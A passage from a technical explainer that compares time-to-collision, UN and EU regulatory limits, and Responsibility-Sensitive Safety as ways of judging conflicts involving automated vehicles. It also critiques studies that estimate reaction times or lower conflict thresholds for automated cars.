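When another vehicle cuts in and shortens the gap, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity, without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. An automated vehicle that follows the regulation may therefore stay close behind the other vehicle for several seconds. A measure based on time gaps could count this as risky driving, but TTC would not once the speeds matched.

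### The careful human driver

UN Regulation 157 defines unreasonable risk for automated vehicles as a higher level of risk than that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. An annex gives two computer models of a competent and careful human driver, which engineers can use to work out whether a crash was preventable. The United Nations expects automated systems to prevent some crashes that these models could not.

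The simpler model only brakes. Its risk assessment begins when the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane and takes 0.4 s. Braking starts 0.75 s later, and the brakes need another 0.6 s to reach their full force of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s². In a cut-in, the gap counts as dangerous only if TTC is below 2 s, so the annex contains a fixed threshold, while the main text's threshold varies.

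Suppose a car measuring 1.8 m across the outer edges of its tyres drifts from the middle of a 3.5 m lane at 1 m/s. It passes the 0.375 m mark about 0.78 s before its tyre is 0.3 m over the marking. By then the modelled driver has used 0.78 s of the 1.15 s delay and will start to brake 0.37 s later, which is close to the 0.35 s in the rule. The gradual build-up of braking adds roughly 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, this driver can avoid the crash if TTC at the reference point is at least about 1.0 s. The regulation's limit for the automated system is 0.77 s, and the table gives 1.92 s for a driver who starts reacting only at the reference point. Most of the automated vehicle's apparent advantage therefore disappears when both have observed the drift from the beginning.

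The other model represents a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it, with a reaction time of 0.75 s. It calculates two distances, both assuming that the vehicle ahead brakes at 7 m/s². Comfortable braking at 4 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision at the longer distance, while the shorter one requires 6 m/s². The risk score is 0 above the longer distance, 1 below the shorter one, and changes gradually in between. A score of 0.5 leads to braking at 2 m/s². A separate score covers more urgent situations, in which the driver has to brake even if the vehicle ahead keeps its speed, and raises the braking from 4 towards 6 m/s². Gradual scores avoid the abrupt change at a 1.5 s threshold, where 1.49 s is a conflict and 1.51 s is not, but someone still has to choose the reaction time and the braking values.

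### When another driver has to react

The 0.35 s allowance applies when the automated vehicle has to respond. When it changes lanes, UN Regulation 157 gives the driver approaching from behind more time. The automated vehicle should try not to make that driver slow down. If traffic makes this unavoidable, the driver must not need to brake at more than 3 m/s², and braking is usually calculated as starting 1.4 s after the lane-change manoeuvre begins. This delay falls to 0.4 s if the sensors have had the whole approaching vehicle in view for at least one second of sideways movement beforehand. The gap between the vehicles must remain at least the distance driven in one second.

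Mattas et al. (2025) tested lane changes by three vehicles and found that all of them made the vehicle in the target lane decelerate. One driver-assistance system performed a manoeuvre that was hard for the other vehicle to handle. This problem would not show up in the minimum TTC between the vehicle changing lanes and whatever is ahead of it.

The European Union's rules draw the same distinction for junctions. A 2021 draft required an automated vehicle to leave "sufficient space" and "sufficient time" for others. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) criticized the draft for not defining either phrase. EU Regulation 2022/1426 (EUR-Lex), which covers fully automated vehicles, gives numbers for two situations in which another road user has priority.

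When the automated vehicle turns into a road and merges, the TTC of the vehicle approaching from behind must stay above a limit that depends on both vehicles' speeds. When the automated vehicle crosses another vehicle's path, the limit depends only on the other vehicle's speed, and TTC means the time until that vehicle reaches the point where the paths intersect. Unlike TTC as usually defined, this time is finite even if the automated vehicle will have cleared the point before the other vehicle arrives. Both limits in the regulation are based on an assumed reaction time of 1.5 s and braking of no more than 3 m/s² by the other driver.

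With those values, the braking formula gives a limit of 3.4 s for merging at a closing speed of 40 km/h and 3.8 s for crossing in front of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. An automated vehicle's turn across an oncoming car that was 2.5 s from the intersection point would fall well short of the EU limit, but it would count as normal in a study with a fixed 1.5 s threshold.

When another vehicle cuts in front of the automated vehicle, the EU limit at the same closing speed of 40 km/h is 1.18 s. The regulation assumes that the brakes come on after 0.1 s and take another 0.3 s to reach full force, and about half of that 0.3 s is lost time. The limit for merging is 2.2 s longer. About 1.25 s of the difference comes from people's longer reaction time, and the rest from expecting them to brake half as hard as the automated vehicle.

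The EU assumes that a vehicle carrying people who are standing or not wearing seat belts brakes at only 2.4 m/s² after a cut-in. Its limit at 40 km/h is therefore 2.47 s, more than twice the limit for other automated vehicles, even though the assumed delay is slightly shorter. So a single lower threshold for all automated vehicles would be too low for a shuttle bus with standing passengers.

Manufacturers may depart from the EU's values if they document their own measures and assumptions and support them with data from vehicles in service. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the TTC limits unchanged when it added rules for automated valet parking. In a car park, the system may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid colliding with anything in or entering its path, whatever the TTC.

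Regulators are now relying less on fixed limits of this kind. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to a session report published by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on a manufacturer's safety management, documented safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail criteria. A manufacturer can use TTC in its safety case, but it will have to justify the threshold. Another GlobalAutoRegs entry describes a proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are already approved under the new rules.

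### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The UN cut-in formula assumes that the vehicle ahead holds its speed. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, drops that assumption. It proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into distances that a computer can check.

The three engineers argue that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot escape if one of them steers into it. RSS therefore aims for a vehicle that never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. They also doubt that near misses can establish safety. When discussing disengagements, where a test driver takes over from the computer, they write that the link between almost having an accident and having one probably does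 not hold in difficult, rare cases.

For one vehicle following another, RSS sets this minimum gap:

minimum gap = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² ÷ 2b − v₂² ÷ 2B

Here v₁ is the follower's speed and v₂ is the leader's. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time, so the first two terms give the distance it covers before braking. The third term is its braking distance at b, the minimum deceleration RSS requires. The last term subtracts the leader's braking distance at its maximum deceleration, B. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero. With a stationary leader and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the reaction distance plus the braking distance, as in the TTC derivation.

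RSS has a similar formula for the sideways distance between vehicles, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. The follower then has the response time ρ to react, after which it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again. It can start by braking gently only while the gap is still longer than the minimum.

Antonsson (2024), in *A General Measure of Collision Hazard in Traffic*, lists the five rules that make up RSS:

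- keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead
- leave enough sideways distance when cutting in
- give other vehicles the right of way
- take care where visibility is limited
- avoid a crash if this is possible without causing another

The right-of-way rule requires a vehicle without priority to keep enough distance to give way where two routes meet. The vehicle with priority must still brake for anyone who fails to yield, if it can do so in time. TTC and PET have the same values whichever vehicle had priority. If a human driver ignores a stop sign and an automated vehicle brakes to avoid a crash, TTC records a conflict between the two, while RSS also identifies who should have given way.

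### Where TTC and RSS disagree

In the tailgating example from earlier, RSS identifies a danger that TTC misses. Both cars travel at 15 m/s with 5 m between them, so TTC is infinite. For a response time of 0.5 s, follower acceleration of up to 2 m/s² during that time, minimum follower braking of 4 m/s² and maximum leader braking of 8 m/s², the RSS minimum distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or about 26 m. The cars are about 21 m too close, and the follower could not stop in time if the leader braked hard.

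The opposite can happen at low speed. If an automated vehicle creeps at 2 m/s towards a stationary queue 2.5 m ahead, its TTC is 1.25 s, which is a conflict under the usual threshold. With the same values as before, RSS requires a gap of 1 + 0.25 + 1.125, or about 2.4 m, so the vehicle is just far enough away. With a response time of 1.5 s, the minimum would be 8.4 m and the situation would be dangerous under RSS too. The two measures disagree here only because the vehicle responds quickly, so a TTC threshold meant for human drivers can misclassify an automated vehicle.

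TTC and RSS also differ when road users are hidden. An automated vehicle that drives fast past a row of parked vans has no TTC to a child standing between them, because its sensors have not detected the child. The RSS rule on limited visibility still requires it to slow down.

Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, compared 33 safety measures, including TTC, RSS and one based on UN Regulation 157. They applied 51 versions of these measures to ordinary driving on German motorways and to a set of crashes and near misses, always with one vehicle following another on a straight road. They converted each measure's results into categories and scored how well each pair of measures agreed, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The average was 0.65. Following on a straight road is the simplest case these measures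 have to handle, so they probably would not agree better at a busy junction. The study does not establish which measure is right, so a researcher who adopted RSS instead of TTC would count different encounters without knowing whether the new count was more accurate.

### Failed assumptions and chosen parameters

All of these formulas assume that the vehicle has detected the danger. If a system reacts in 0.35 s but its sensors take an extra second to recognize a car, the limit at a closing speed of 10 m/s rises from 1.18 to 2.18 s, close to the figure for a person who reacts in 1.5 s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from driving decisions and propose that at least two independent systems be able to detect each object. RSS itself is a test of whether the decisions are safe when the hardware and software work without errors.

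The formulas also depend on grip and working brakes. If a wet road or worn brakes reduced the available deceleration from 6 to 3 m/s², the limit at a closing speed of 10 m/s would rise from 1.18 to 2.02 s. At 1 m/s², which is possible on ice, it would be 5.35 s. The EU applies its cut-in limits regardless of environmental conditions, so a vehicle that could not brake at 6 m/s² would have to compensate, for instance by driving more slowly to reduce the closing speed.

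A mathematical proof does not remove these assumptions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to prove that vehicles obeying the RSS rule for distances along the road do not collide. The proof applies to a real car only if the car moves as the model predicts, so the researchers also generated code to compare the model with simulated driving. Other parts of RSS are less precise. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that the RSS rules had not been written in a logic that would allow their consequences to be derived, and set out to write them in one.

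The RSS safety guarantee also does not fully extend to mixed traffic. *Vision Zero* (2019), a later paper on the model, gives the guarantee for traffic in which everyone complies with the model's rules, but human drivers often follow too closely and cut in too sharply. An automated vehicle that restores its RSS distance each time may have to keep dropping back, which the drivers behind it may not expect.

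Antonsson objects that only the rules on following and cutting in contain a measurable distance, and that five rules cannot cover the complexity of traffic. Antonsson's company, Streetscope, sells a competing measure, but the first objection is fair if the goal is to score encounters. RSS classifies a gap only as safe or dangerous, so a researcher who wants to know how dangerous it is has to add a scale, much as the UN's model of an anticipating driver does.

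The choice of parameters is the most serious difficulty in comparing studies. In the tailgating example, the RSS minimum was 26 m when the follower braked at 4 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s². If both brake at 6 m/s², it falls to about 10 m. A car following 12 m behind at that speed is therefore dangerous under the first set of values and safe under the second. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to be settled with regulators, which is reasonable for a rule about responsibility. But a developer who picks them alone has more ways to improve a vehicle's score than one who can only move a TTC threshold. Raising the response time from 0.5 to 1.5 s increases the 26 m minimum to 51 m, though researchers can measure a vehicle's actual response time on the road, unlike acceptable braking, which has to be chosen.

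## How fast automated vehicles react when following another car

Every braking formula includes a reaction time, which researchers can estimate from recordings of one vehicle following another. *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment* (2025), which reports on a two-year US project, estimated it for automated vehicles and used it as a TTC threshold. The researchers objected that most studies use 1.5 s for both automated and human-driven vehicles, although automated vehicles can travel closer together. Other field studies have found that automated vehicles respond much more slowly, in some cases more slowly than human drivers.

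### Two ways to estimate reaction time

The researchers used cross-correlation and visibility graphs to estimate how quickly automated vehicles react to the traffic they follow. The mean estimated reaction time was 0.95 s on freeways and 1.05 s on arterials, which are main roads with intersections.

Cross-correlation estimates reaction time by comparing a record of the stimulus with a record of the response. In *openACC*, Makridis, Mattas and colleagues (2020) used the speed difference between the two vehicles as the stimulus and the follower's acceleration as the response. Software shifts one record in time against the other and calculates how well they match after each step. The shift that gives the best match is the estimated reaction time. If the speed difference starts to change at 20.0 s and the follower's acceleration changes in the same pattern from 21.0 s, the estimate is 1.0 s.

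This gives one number for the whole recording. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) notes that getting a distribution of reaction times requires cutting the recording by hand into one piece per event. Otherwise, a quick response to hard braking and a slow response to a slight change of speed are combined into one estimate.

A visibility graph can pick out individual events. It plots each speed measurement as a point and connects two points if a straight line between them passes above all the measurements in between. If successive speeds are 15, 12, 13 and 14 m/s, the first and last points are connected, but they would not be if the second speed were 16 m/s. A peak between two dips usually has many connections because lines from it pass above the dips, so the connections help locate the moments when a vehicle begins to slow down. Matching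 these moments in the leader's and follower's records gives a delay for each event. The method works best when speed changes abruptly, because a gentle change has a broad peak with no obvious starting point.

### Using reaction time as the threshold

The researchers found no potential conflicts involving automated vehicles in their data when they used critical TTC values of 0.95 s and 1.05 s. They concluded that this agreed with earlier studies and proved the vehicles' safety benefits.

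However, a threshold equal to the reaction time leaves no time to brake. By the braking formula in the previous section, a vehicle that reacts in 0.95 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs a TTC of about 1.4 s at a closing speed of 5 m/s, 1.8 s at 10 m/s and 2.6 s at 20 m/s. Suppose such a vehicle is 10 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s. Its TTC is 1.0 s, so the encounter does not count as a conflict under the freeway threshold. But if the vehicle has only just detected the danger, the gap will shrink to 0.5 m before it starts braking, and the vehicles will collide at a closing speed of nearly 10 m/s.

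Reaction time alone is too low a TTC threshold for a vehicle that has not started braking, because it leaves no time to slow down. Once the vehicle is braking, as it probably is by the time TTC reaches its minimum, its reaction time is irrelevant to the threshold. For example, a vehicle braking at 6 m/s² and still closing at 10 m/s needs a TTC of 0.83 s, however long it took to respond.

The measured reaction times are a reason to raise the usual 1.5 s threshold in many encounters. With a reaction time of 0.95 s and the same hard braking, 1.5 s is enough only up to a closing speed of 6.6 m/s (24 km/h). A vehicle on a freeway can easily approach a queue faster than that.

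Finding no conflicts is also weak evidence of safety, because lowering the threshold can never increase the count, however the vehicle behaves. If the count is zero at 0.95 s, there could still be any number of encounters between 0.95 and 1.5 s. To show that automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, the researchers would have to apply the same threshold to both on the same roads. They would also need a lot of data, because zero conflicts in 1,000 independent encounters would still be consistent with a true rate of about 3 per 1,000.

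A threshold based on the mean reaction time also makes no allowance for slower responses, which are the ones most likely to end in a crash. For example, a vehicle that usually reacts in 0.8 s but occasionally takes 3 s could have a mean of 0.95 s.

The conclusion that automated vehicles follow others safely may still be correct. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle's Impact on Traffic*, found that 0% of TTC values fell below a threshold of 2 s when a Waymo automated vehicle was following a human driver. This is better evidence than a count of zero at 0.95 s, because the threshold is higher and the researchers also applied it to human drivers.

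### Slower responses in other field studies

Hu and colleagues used recordings Waymo released from its vehicles in San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View. They found 196 cases of a Waymo vehicle following a human driver, 274 of a human driver following a Waymo vehicle and 1,032 of one human driver following another. Each recording lasts only 20 s, and just 3.5% come from freeways. They located abrupt changes in each vehicle's speed with wavelets, short wave-shaped functions that match a sudden change well and a steady stretch poorly. They defined response time as the time between the leader's change in speed and the follower's.

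The Waymo vehicles took 2.42 s on average to respond, compared with 1.80 s for human drivers following other human drivers. The Waymo vehicles were slower for every type of speed change, but the difference was only marginally significant when the follower went from a constant speed to braking, the change that matters most for rear-end crashes.

Makridis and colleagues tested 11 commercial adaptive cruise control systems, which keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver remains responsible. In 2018 and 2019, they drove lines of two to five cars on Italian motorways and a Swedish test track, and the first car occasionally changed speed. The shortest response time they estimated for each system ranged from 1.6 s for a Hyundai to 2.6 s for a BMW. They described these times as similar to those of human drivers and "by no means instantaneous".

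| Follower | Source | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated vehicles on freeways | *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment* | 0.95 s (mean) |
| Automated vehicles on arterials | *Investigation of Key Safety Measures for Pre and Post-Deployment* | 1.05 s (mean) |
| 11 adaptive cruise control systems | Makridis and colleagues | 1.6–2.6 s (minimum for each system) |
| Waymo vehicles behind human drivers | Hu and colleagues | 2.42 s (mean) |
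| Human drivers behind human drivers | Hu and colleagues | 1.80 s (mean) |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the vehicles, roads and methods differ. But the method probably does not explain the whole difference, since the US project and the cruise control tests both used cross-correlation.

If researchers consistently used response time as the threshold, the threshold in the Waymo data would be 2.42 s for the automated vehicle and 1.80 s for a human driver. The automated vehicle would have the higher threshold, the opposite of what the US project proposed, and more of its encounters could count as conflicts simply because it responds gently.

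### Computing delay, comfort and emergencies

A computer can detect that the car ahead has slowed down in less than two seconds. *REACT* (2025) describes a collision-avoidance system with an average response latency of about 35 to 50 ms on a small computer that can be carried in a car. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by at most about half a metre in that time. Sensors, tracking software and brakes add more delay, but most of a 2.4 s response time must have another cause.

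Hu and colleagues infer that the Waymo vehicles delay their response on purpose. They assume that the vehicles take about as long as a person to detect a change and decide what to do, and attribute the remaining difference to deliberate delay. Speed records cannot confirm this because they do not show when the computer detected the change, but the distances the vehicles kept make it plausible. In the distributions that Hu and colleagues fitted, the median time headway was about 3.5 s for the Waymo vehicles and 2.7 s for human drivers. A vehicle with more room ahead can ignore small fluctuations in the leader's speed and still brake gently if the leader really is slowing down.

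The way a vehicle controls its distance can create an apparent delay. Suppose the closing speed rises and falls in a regular cycle of 8 s, and the follower's computer adjusts its acceleration instantly, based only on the distance to the vehicle ahead. The distance keeps shrinking until the closing speed falls to zero, so it is shortest a quarter of a cycle, or 2 s, after the closing speed peaks. The follower brakes hardest at that point, so cross-correlation gives a response time of 2 s even though the computer reacts without delay.

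Ordinary car-following data thus mostly measure the planned, comfortable response. Makridis and colleagues say that their estimates apply to normal, non-critical driving and that safety studies should instead use the response times of automatic emergency braking. They had no such measurements and listed them as future work.

To measure an emergency response, researchers need to know when the danger became apparent and when the vehicle started to respond. *Automated brake onset detection in naturalistic driving data*, published by Waymo, notes that earlier studies found the start of the response by manual annotation or from pedal signals. Neither is practical for the other road users in a large set of sensor recordings. Waymo's algorithm instead approximates a vehicle's acceleration with straight-line segments to find when braking began. Deciding when the danger became apparent is harder,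 especially if the vehicle ahead slows gradually.

Human drivers also wait on purpose, even in emergencies. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues, 2026) combined simulator and real-world data on drivers who met a vehicle on the wrong side of the road. When the vehicle crossed the centre line 2.5 s before impact, drivers began to brake about 1.5 s later. When it crossed about 3.5 s before impact, they typically waited 2.2 s. They used the extra time mostly to see whether the other driver would return to the correct lane, and when that happened, a delayed response was associated with avoiding the crash. Assuming a single reaction time is therefore as questionable for human drivers as it is for automated vehicles.

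A slow, comfortable response can still reduce safety further back in a line of cars. In the first Italian tests, the cruise control sometimes responded so late that the car approached the leader quickly and then braked uncomfortably hard. This never happened when a person drove the following car. In a line of five cars with the shortest distance setting, the minimum TTC decreased from one car to the next, to 4 s for the last. That is far above 1.5 s, but Makridis and colleagues expected that cars further back in a longer line could face a high collision risk, even if the first car braked very gently.

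One reason is that cruise control can detect only one or two vehicles ahead, while an attentive driver can see a slowdown several cars away. *An empirical response time analysis for automated vehicles systems* (2021) found significantly shorter response times in systems whose vehicles communicate with each other. The problem extends beyond older cruise control. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a driving model to recordings of automated and human-driven vehicles. In most of the conditions they examined, automated followers were more likely than human ones to amplify slow changes in speed. They also warn that many simulations of mixed traffic use assumed or borrowed driving parameters, so simulated differences between automated and human-driven vehicles may come partly from those parameters.

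### Human drivers behind an automated vehicle

In *Analyzing Crash Potential in Mixed Traffic with Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles*, Sharma (2019) studied how human drivers react when an automated vehicle brakes in front of them. At Texas A&M University, 48 participants in a driving simulator each followed another car along a straight 4 km road with eight stop signs and a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h). For half of them, the lead car was a simulated automated vehicle that braked at a constant 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 m/s² and accelerated at 0.5 m/s². For the other half, the lead car copied the recorded speeds of four experienced drivers. The experiment did not use a real automated driving system, so it tested two styles of driving.

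Sharma used six measures, each with a threshold from earlier research:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| TTC | 2 s |
| Inverse TTC (1 ÷ TTC) | 0.5 per second |
| Modified TTC, which includes acceleration | 4 s |
| Required deceleration | 3.40 m/s² |
| Jerk (rate of change of acceleration) | −9.9 m/s³ |
| Warning index, based on braking distance | below 0 |

The simulator recorded data once per second, and any record that crossed at least one threshold counted as a conflict event. If the distance between the cars then fell below 2 m within ten seconds, Sharma classed the event as a high-risk near-crash. Sharma counted 145 high-risk near-crashes behind the automated leader and 114 behind the human-like one, and concluded that participants were more likely to have one behind the automated vehicle.

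The other counts do not support this conclusion. Participants had 670 conflict events behind the automated leader and 780 behind the human-like one. Trips behind the automated leader took longer, so they produced more records. High-risk near-crashes made up 1.3% of all records behind the automated leader and 1.4% behind the human-like one. Nine participants accounted for all 145 of these near-crashes, and one encounter lasting several seconds could count several times.

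The thresholds affected the results too. Modified TTC identified 319 of the 378 low- and high-risk near-crashes behind the automated leader, while ordinary TTC identified 74. Suppose both cars travel at the same speed, 25 m apart, close to the average distance in this half of the experiment. If the leader brakes at 3.25 m/s², modified TTC immediately drops to 3.9 s, and the event counts as a conflict before the participant can react. If it brakes at 1 m/s², modified TTC is 7.1 s and there is no conflict. Part of the count therefore reflects the braking that Sharma programmed.

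Distance is an imperfect check on these events because drivers are normally close together at a stop sign. The one-second recording interval is also a problem because it is about as long as the reaction times in the US project.

*Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020) emphasizes a difference in braking. Overall, participants' deceleration differed from the automated leader's but not from the human-like leader's. However, the difference was not significant when the researchers tested each of the four automated braking patterns separately. The clearest effect was on distance, with participants staying an average of 24.6 m behind the automated leader and 46.1 m behind the human-like one. Participants quickly caught up with the automated leader because it accelerated so slowly after each stop.

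### Whose reaction time matters

Suppose a human driver follows an automated vehicle at 48 km/h with a gap of 12 m, about the average gap behind the automated leader in Sharma's conflict events. The automated vehicle brakes to a stop at 3.25 m/s². To avoid a collision, the human driver must brake at 4.6 m/s² if they take 1.5 s to react, but only 2.7 m/s² if they take 0.5 s. If the automated vehicle brakes at only 1 m/s², a driver who takes 1.5 s to react needs just 1.1 m/s². The automated vehicle's own reaction time affects these results only indirectly, because a vehicle that detects a hazard late may have to brake harder.

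The Waymo data suggest that human drivers following an automated vehicle deserve at least as much attention as the automated vehicle's own following. Human drivers took about as long to respond behind a Waymo vehicle (1.84 s) as behind another human driver (1.80 s), and the difference was not significant. But nearly 10% of their TTC values behind a Waymo vehicle were below 2 s, the highest share of the three groups. Human drivers also stopped closer to Waymo vehicles, with an average spacing in a stationary queue (including one car length) of 6.7 m, compared with 7.9 m behind a human driver.

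A single threshold of about 1 s would therefore be too low for many encounters involving an automated vehicle. *Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025), a method from the self-driving company Nuro, avoids this problem by identifying which road user started the conflict and which had to respond. It then estimates when the responder reacted and simulates how a human might have behaved instead.

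## Simulation studies that give automated vehicles a lower threshold

Few vehicles on today's roads are automated, so researchers have to use simulation to estimate how safe traffic would be if 50% or 100% of vehicles were automated. Some keep the 1.5 s TTC threshold for human drivers but count a conflict between automated vehicles only when TTC falls below 1.0, 0.75 or 0.5 s. They usually find that automation reduces conflicts, but part of the reduction can come from the lower threshold.

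### From simulated traffic to a conflict count

The researcher builds a model of a real road in a simulator such as VISSIM, Aimsun or SUMO and adjusts it until its traffic volumes or queues match measurements. The model has one vehicle type for human drivers and another for automated vehicles, with different settings for acceleration and distance to the vehicle ahead. The researcher first runs the model without automated vehicles, then raises their share in steps of 25% up to 100%. Simulators vary details such as arrival times at random, so each share usually needs ten to twenty runs.

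SSAM then finds the conflicts in the simulated trajectories. It does not distinguish automated vehicles from human-driven ones, but it lists the identification numbers of both vehicles in each conflict. The researcher matches these numbers to vehicle types and can then discard, for example, every encounter between two automated vehicles with a minimum TTC above 1.0 s. This filtering happens after the simulation, so the lower threshold does not affect how any vehicle drives.

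### An intersection and a roundabout

Morando, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Studying the Safety Impact of Autonomous Vehicles Using Simulation-Based Surrogate Safety Measures*, applied this procedure to a signalized intersection in Melbourne and a roundabout in Schenectady, New York. An earlier simulation had assumed that automated vehicles would drive more cautiously than people. Morando and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if they drove closer together, which would let a road carry more traffic. They took two sets of VISSIM settings from earlier reports:

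| Setting | Human drivers | Automated, set 1 | Automated, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap when stationary | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.75 m |
| Time gap when following | 0.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.45 s |
| Extra distance allowed before closing up | 4 m | 0 m | 2 m |
| Acceleration from standstill | 3.5 m/s² | 3.9 m/s² | 3.5 m/s² |
| Vehicles observed ahead | 2 | 10 | 2 |

At 70 km/h, the stationary gap and the time gap together come to about 19 m for a human driver and 10 m for an automated vehicle. If the vehicle ahead is 10 m/s slower, TTC at these distances is 1.9 s for the human driver and 1.0 s for the automated vehicle.

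The researchers kept 1.5 s for any pair that included a human driver. For pairs of automated vehicles they tried both 1.0 s and 0.75 s, arguing that these vehicles could react much faster than people, particularly if they communicated with each other. The PET threshold was SSAM's default of 5 s throughout. With the first set of settings and the 0.75 s threshold, they counted these average numbers of conflicts per simulated hour:

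| Automated share | Intersection | Change | Roundabout | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 863.3 | – | 449.1 | – |
| 25% | 716.2 | −17% | 449.9 | 0% |
| 50% | 623.1 | −28% | 407.6 | −9% |
| 75% | 510.1 | −41% | 331.9 | −26% |
| 100% | 411.9 | −52% | 172.9 | −62% |

With a threshold of 1.0 s, full automation reduced conflicts by only about 20% at the intersection and 29% at the roundabout. That leaves roughly 690 conflicts at the intersection, compared with 412 at a threshold of 0.75 s, so about 280 encounters had a minimum TTC between 0.75 s and 1.0 s.

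Morando and colleagues did not report a count at 1.5 s for pairs of automated vehicles. The automated fleet would match the human drivers' 863 conflicts at that threshold if about 170 more encounters had a minimum TTC between 1.0 and 1.5 s. This seems likely, since 280 fell in an interval half as wide. With the same threshold for both, full automation might well have increased the number of conflicts.

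Pairs that include a human driver allow a fairer comparison because their threshold did not change. If vehicles mixed at random and every pair was as likely to conflict as in human traffic, then with 50% automated vehicles, these pairs would have three-quarters of the original number of conflicts. That would be about 647 conflicts at the intersection, where the simulation produced 537, or 17% fewer. At the roundabout, it would be about 337, and the simulation produced 359, or 7% more. By this rough estimate, the simulated driving reduced conflicts at the intersection but not at the roundabout.

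Morando and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is a major factor, yet still conclude that automated vehicles can improve safety while reducing delay when they make up a large share of traffic. But the shorter gaps that reduce delay also reduce TTC, and the lower threshold offsets this. An automated vehicle that follows at half the distance with the same closing speed has half the TTC, so halving the threshold from 1.5 to 0.75 s gives the same conflict count as if the vehicle had kept the full distance.

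### The same traffic, counted twice

A small invented example shows how much the threshold can matter. Suppose a researcher records ten encounters between human drivers and ten between automated vehicles at the same junction, with these minimum TTC values in seconds:

- human drivers: 0.7, 0.8, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1
- automated vehicles: 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.4, 1.7, 2.1, 2.8

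| Threshold for human drivers | Threshold for automated vehicles | Human conflicts | Automated conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 5 | 7 |
| 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 5 | 2 |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 2 | 2 |

With different TTC thresholds, the same vehicle movements give the automated vehicles 40% more conflicts than the human drivers, 60% fewer, or the same number. The result depends on whether the five automated-vehicle encounters with a minimum TTC between 1.1 and 1.4 s count as conflicts. Excluding them is correct if the vehicles were in control and wrong if they had detected something late. Minimum TTC is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which occurred.

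Arshad, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on Control Delay & Safety*, found a similar reversal in a full simulation. They modelled a signalized interchange in Dubai that carries more than 5,000 vehicles an hour and used three styles of automated driving built into VISSIM. They counted conflicts in the same runs twice, once with a threshold of 1.5 s for every vehicle and once with a threshold of 1.0 s whenever the following vehicle was automated.

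With 1.5 s for every vehicle, conflicts increased with the automated share for all three styles. The only exception was the aggressive style at a share of 50%, which had 2.3% fewer conflicts than human drivers. With 1.0 s for automated followers, the results at full automation were:

| Cars | Time gap | Conflicts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | – | 881 | – |
| Automated, cautious | 1.5 s | 1,491 | +69% |
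| Automated, normal | 0.9 s | 646 | −27% |
| Automated, aggressive | 0.6 s | 453 | −49% |

The fully aggressive fleet therefore had more than 881 conflicts under the common 1.5 s threshold and 453 under the lower 1.0 s threshold, so at least 428 of its encounters fell between the two. Arshad and colleagues lowered the threshold to avoid overestimating conflicts and concluded that the aggressive style was the safest, but their count at 1.5 s does not support calling it safer than human driving.

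The cautious style had the most conflicts even with the lower threshold. Arshad and colleagues attribute this to abrupt braking and frequent stops. Average delay also rose by 90.6%, and some of the conflicts may come from cars creeping forward in congestion.

Congestion can also distort a conflict count in the other direction. In one part of the simulation by Bello and colleagues, automated vehicles that stopped receiving messages from the traffic signals ran 1.7 times as many red lights. Yet rear-end conflicts fell because the queues cleared, with the largest drop among aggressive human drivers. The researchers warn that anyone looking only at conflict counts would wrongly conclude that the intersection had become safer.

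### How researchers choose the threshold

Lowering the threshold for automated vehicles is common, but many studies use the same threshold for all vehicles. *Studying traffic safety during the transition period* (Miqdady, de Oña and colleagues, 2023) lists 13 earlier simulations. Six applied a TTC threshold of 1.5 s to all vehicles, and one applied 2.0 s. Four used lower thresholds for automated vehicles, between 0.5 and 1.0 s. No threshold is listed for the other two.

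The studies with lower values also differ in when they apply them. Morando and colleagues used them only when both vehicles were automated, while others used them whenever the follower was. If an automated vehicle approaches a human-driven car from behind and TTC falls to 1.2 s, that is a conflict under the first rule but not the second. The second rule makes more sense for car-following, because the follower has to brake. PET thresholds varied too, and one study lowered its threshold from 5 s to 1.65 s for automated followers.

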